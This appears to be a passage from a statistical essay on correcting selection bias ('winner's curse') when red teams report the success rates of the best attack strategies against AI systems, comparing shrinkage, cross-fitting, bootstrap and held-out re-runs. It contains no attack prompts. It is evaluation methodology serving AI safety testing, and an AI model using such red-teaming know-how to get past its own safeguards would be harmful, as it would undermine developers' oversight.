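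Berman and colleagues use simulations to test shrinkage on winners. One set imitates an online testing platform where 82% of product versions have no effect, with 5,700 visitors divided among two to ten versions. With few versions, shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error for the winner, while cross-fitting had the smallest bias. As the number of versions grew, shrinkage became more competitive on bias, but bootstrap corrections came to have smaller squared error. This is surprising, since more versions should make the spread easier to estimate. One possible reason is that a single normal prior fits badly when most versions are identical and a few differ, a pattern that may also hold for attacks on a well-defended system.

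## Which remedy answers which question

No remedy did best in every simulation by Berman and colleagues. The right choice, which was sometimes to leave the estimate uncorrected, depended on how much the options really differed and on what the reader wanted to know.

### Seven ways to judge a correction

The main simulations compare two options. Each test divides 20 to 100 participants equally between them, and their true values differ by zero to one standard deviation of an individual result. Berman and colleagues ran 20,000 tests for each setting and judged every method on seven criteria. Three concern the winner's true value: the estimate's bias, its mean squared error, and how often a 95% interval contains that value. Three more apply the same measures to the true value of the best option, which may not be the winner. The seventh is regret, the loss from picking the wrong option.

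They tested sample splitting, cross-fitting, shrinkage, the hybrid intervals of Andrews and colleagues, and several bootstrap corrections, which estimate the winner's luck by simulating repeat tests and then subtract it. They also developed intervals from empirical likelihood. These include every possible true value that fits the data after only moderate reweighting of the observations, and the cutoff for how much reweighting is allowed changes when the options look tied.

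The table gives the methods they recommend.

| True difference (standard deviations) | Bias, winner's own value | Bias, best option's value | Squared error | Intervals | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction | Hybrid for the winner, empirical likelihood for the best | No correction |
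| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |

A red team can't apply the first column directly, because a larger test detects the same difference more easily. In these simulations, 0.8 standard deviations is between 1.8 and 4 standard errors of the measured gap. For two strategies with true rates near 30% and 100 requests each, that is a gap of 12 to 26 points. In case B, where 20 strategies of varying strength each face 100 requests, the two highest scores are only about 5 points apart on average. Red teams will therefore often find their top strategies nearly tied, which is when the choice of correction matters most.

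### What it costs to remove the bias

A direct calculation for two equally good options shows the cost in variance. The unit is the standard error of one option's full measurement.

| Method | Bias | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Shrinkage | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 1.32 |
| Sample splitting | 0 | 2.00 |

The two unbiased methods have larger squared errors than no correction. Shrinkage has the smallest squared error. Berman and colleagues also recommend shrinkage in their table, but they recommend the bootstrap in their conclusion.

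The bootstrap leaves some bias because it treats the measured gap as the true one. If two options have the same standard error SE and their measured rates are g apart, it subtracts

√2 × SE × φ( g / (√2 × SE) )

The correction would be the right size if g were the true gap. But two equally good options almost always score differently, so g is too large and the correction removes only about 70% of the bias on average.

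The usual confidence intervals for cross-fitting can be too narrow because its two estimates are correlated. Suppose option A gets lucky in the first half of the data. That luck leads to A being measured on the second half. If the second half also picks A, the same luck inflates A's measurement on the first half. The usual formula therefore understates the variance of the two estimates' average. Berman and colleagues show that for two tied options, the true variance is 1 + 1/π, or 1.32, times what the formula gives. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only about 91% of the time. For 20 equally good strategies, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1.18 and coverage of about 93%.

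Sample splitting also increases regret, because it leaves less data for choosing a strategy. With two strategies whose true success rates are 50% and 45%, and 200 requests, average regret is 0.8 points when choosing on all the requests and 1.2 points when choosing on half. Subtracting an estimated bias afterwards doesn't change regret, because the choice of strategy stays the same.

Berman and colleagues repeated the comparison with yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to red-team data. The rankings for bias and squared error hardly changed. But in small samples, intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method missed the true value too often, while empirical likelihood intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. Red teams with a few dozen requests per strategy have some reason to prefer empirical likelihood intervals.

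### Counting the strategies correctly

Another way to correct the winner's rate is to subtract the bias expected for the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* tested this on its tables of prompts and questions. It compared six ways of reporting the best prompt on bias, squared error and the coverage of 90% intervals. The six were no correction, a single split, cross-fitting, a bootstrap, and two formulas for the expected maximum, one using the raw number of prompts and the other the effective number.

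Correcting with the effective number gave better results than correcting with the raw number on all three criteria, and on squared error it matched or beat every other method. Correcting with the raw number was worse than reporting the uncorrected score.

In Case B, the correction makes the estimate worse. The winner scores 51%, but its true rate is 47.5% on average, so the score is 3.5 points too high. Subtracting the bias expected for 20 equally good strategies, which is 1.87 standard errors of 5 points each, lowers the estimate to about 42%, nearly 6 points too low. In general, a correction increases the average error when it is more than twice the real bias. These 20 strategies are independent, so the correction is too large only because it ignores the real differences between them. An effective number of strategies fitted to the observed bias would be about two and a half instead of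 20, because it would reflect those differences.

The preprint may succeed with very low effective numbers of candidates partly because two errors cancel. Those numbers look too low, but its formula may use the bound √(2 ln m), which is too high for so few candidates. If it does, an effective number of 3.5 gives a bias of 1.58 standard errors, close to the observed 1.76 or more. A red team that used the same low number in the exact formula would correct too little.

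The preprint also checked whether resampling a stored table is a fair substitute for a live search. Resampling reproduced the bias of one evolutionary prompt search within a 90% prediction band on all three tasks. A red team that records which strategy broke which request could resample those records to study its own selection bias without new model calls.

### More strategies or more requests

With a fixed number of runs, a team can try many strategies briefly or a few thoroughly. For prompts, the preprint found that the better choice depends on the room for improvement. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, almost the whole budget should go to test questions rather than more prompts. On a task with more room, adding prompts kept helping even though they behaved like only a few independent ones.

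The same trade-off appears in a calculation for a red team with 2,000 runs. The true rates here follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the figures differ slightly from case B's.

| Strategies | Requests per strategy | Winner's true rate | Winner's measured rate is too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 400 | 41.3% | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 47.0% | 3.4 points |
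| 40 | 50 | 48.3% | 7.3 points |
| 80 | 25 | 48.1% | 14.5 points |

Testing 40 strategies instead of 20 finds an attack only 1.3 points stronger and more than doubles the bias. If the true rates had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the winner's true rate would be between 31% and 32% in every row, and the team would do best to use its runs on more requests rather than more strategies.

Held-out confirmation makes a broad search more attractive, because the inflated score no longer goes into the headline. The team could run 40 strategies on 40 requests each and use the remaining 400 runs to measure the winner on new requests, though this requires 400 more good requests. The winner's true rate would average 47.6%, slightly above the result for 20 strategies with 100 requests each. The team's estimate of that rate would be unbiased, with an interval of about plus or minus 5 points.

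### The running example under four methods

The next table applies the main remedies to the winning strategy in case B, which succeeded on 51 of 100 requests. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the true success rate, taken over all strategies with that score.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Typical error | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
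| Uncorrected | 51% | 41–61% | 5.7 points | None |
| Bonferroni | 51% | 36–66% | 5.7 points | No runs, but a wider interval |
| Fresh re-run | 47.5% on average | Estimate ±5 points | 2.5 points | 385 new requests and runs |
| Shrinkage | 47.5% | 39–56% | 4.5 points | No runs, but an assumption about the other strategies |

A fresh re-run needs more than about 120 requests to be more accurate than shrinkage with the right prior. But the prior could be wrong. If the team estimates the spread of true rates at 6 points instead of 10, shrinkage gives 43% and the typical error rises to 6.1 points, slightly more than with no correction.

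The team can also combine the two. If the re-run breaks 183 of 385 requests, adding the prior and both sets of results gives (6 + 51 + 183) / (20 + 100 + 385) = 47.5%, with an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points. Pooling the two sets without the prior would bring back some of the selection bias.

Hu and Tang compared shrinkage with held-out results in their self-improvement loops, using only 16 test questions. The winning instructions' lead over the others in their round was 5.0 points too large on average before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the held-out figure afterwards. Shrinkage also removed most of the average error in the total gains reported by 151 complete runs, but the averages for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage cannot correct an error that the whole group shares, because it only moves candidates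 toward the group's average. Fresh questions can correct that error, which is a reason to prefer them whenever the team can get enough.

### Matching the remedy to the use

To prove that a break exists, the team only has to reproduce it. Kaur calculates that if the checking procedure would wrongly confirm a break with probability ε, confirming one raises the odds that the system can produce the output by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. A test that finds no break leaves those odds almost unchanged, because a system that can produce the output would still usually pass if the output is rare.

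To report a named attack's success rate, a team should measure that rate again on new requests. If it can't, shrinkage is the best substitute, as long as there are enough similar strategies to estimate the spread and the winner isn't an obvious outlier. Bonferroni is right for a claim such as "at least one of these attacks succeeds on more than 40% of requests", when the main concern is avoiding a false claim. A team that publishes a list of weaknesses should control the false discovery rate instead.

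For ranking attacks, the measured rates are enough if every strategy was tested on the same number of requests, and shrunken rates are better if the numbers differed. The report should make clear that the order is uncertain in either case. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports a set of plausible winners that contains the true best at least 95% of the time. In the running example, comparing each strategy with the winner and applying a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons rules out those below about 32%, which typically leaves eight or nine of the 20.

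A significance test is a poor rule for deciding which attack to develop further. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, requiring a statistically significant improvement before accepting a new instruction reduced the final accuracy gain on one task by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 points for the larger. A red team that develops only statistically significant improvements could miss strong attacks in the same way.

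Correcting each headline rate is not enough to compare two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. "Conceptual coherence" means that the two true quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the reported rates measure them. Suppose a team tries 50 strategies on one system and three on another that is equally robust, with 100 requests per strategy and true rates distributed as in the budget example. Even after a perfect correction for luck, the winning strategies' true rates average about 51% and 38%, because the longer search tends to find a stronger strategy.

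The team should therefore run the same frozen strategies on both systems, with the same new requests, judge and number of attempts. If it wants to know how well each system withstands attacks designed for it, it should search for attacks on each system with the same budget, then retest the strongest strategy from each search on fresh data.

The choice of what to estimate can also reverse the conclusion about whether a change helped. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, the model Yi-1.5 got 19.6% of math questions right with its default prompt. The best prompt from one search scored 21.4%, but the weighted average for the whole shortlist was 19.3%. The gap between those last two scores reflects luck, but also the fact that SIREN estimates the shortlist's average rather than the best prompt's score.

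For a release decision, the developer should set a limit in advance and compare it with an upper bound on the attack's success rate, not with the estimate. Suppose it will release a system only if it is 95% confident that the named attack succeeds on less than 55% of requests. A score of 51 in 100 has a one-sided upper bound of 59%, so the system fails. If the re-run on 385 requests gives 47.5%, the bound falls to 52% and the system passes.

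Kaur points out that rescoring or aggregating existing results cannot add evidence. This matters most for rare harms. If a system gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a developer needs to run 299 independent tests to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers. At a rate of one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 tests. At some point the developer has to rely on something other than more prompts, such as a stronger attack or limits on what the system can do.

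Kaur also lists three requirements for inferring safety in use from test results: enough data to detect the harm, test requests that represent real ones, and robustness beyond the prompts tested. The remedies for selection bias help only with the first requirement.

### Should a safety report keep the highest figure?

Shrinking a success rate conflicts with the sound security practice of planning for the worst. Attackers use whichever attack works best, and underestimating an attack can do far more harm than overestimating it. Shrinkage lowers the figures that cause the most concern. On this view, a report should publish the highest measured rate and treat the selection bias as a safety margin.

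But nobody chose the size of that margin. If understating a rate by one point is c times as bad as overstating it by one point, the best single figure to report is the one that the true rate falls below with probability c/(c + 1). With c = 9, that is the 90th percentile, which is about 53% in the running example. The uncorrected score is 51%, so a developer who is that cautious should report a higher figure.

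Reporting the raw score also builds in more caution when the test is smaller. Under case B's prior, reporting a score of 51 in 100 makes sense if understating the true rate is about 3.5 times as bad as overstating it. The ratio is about 10 for a score of 13 in 25 and about 2 for 204 in 400. When a defence is chosen for its low measured rate, the selection biases the raw score downward, so reporting it reduces the safety margin.

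An upper bound makes the caution explicit and is easy to calculate for attacks. The true rate of the best of the 20 strategies exceeds that strategy's measured rate by more than 1.64 standard errors in only 5% of tests. The winner's measured rate is at least as high as that strategy's, so the winner's upper bound of 59% also covers the highest true rate among all 20. (If the strategies were tested on different numbers of requests, the team should use the highest of their individual upper bounds.) A report can state that the named attack succeeds on about 47.5% of requests and that the strongest attack tested probably succeeds on no more than 59%. Readers who need a margin can use the second figure instead of adding a margin to an already inflated estimate.

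The objection still applies when one attack is unlike the others, as in the earlier example where shrinkage gave an estimate of 72% for an attack whose true rate was 80%. The team should measure such an attack again before lowering its estimated rate, and publish the raw result in the meantime. An upper bound from the shrunken estimate would not be a safe substitute, since it relies on the same prior.

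It also counts against treating any of these figures as the worst case. The 59% covers only the 20 strategies tested, each used alone. The safety margin for combined or untried attacks has to come from a stronger search or from safeguards that work even after an attack succeeds.

For some harms, a single success would be catastrophic. An attacker who can try many requests is almost certain to succeed whether the attack's success rate is 47.5% or 51%, so the developer should act on the confirmed break without waiting for a better estimate.
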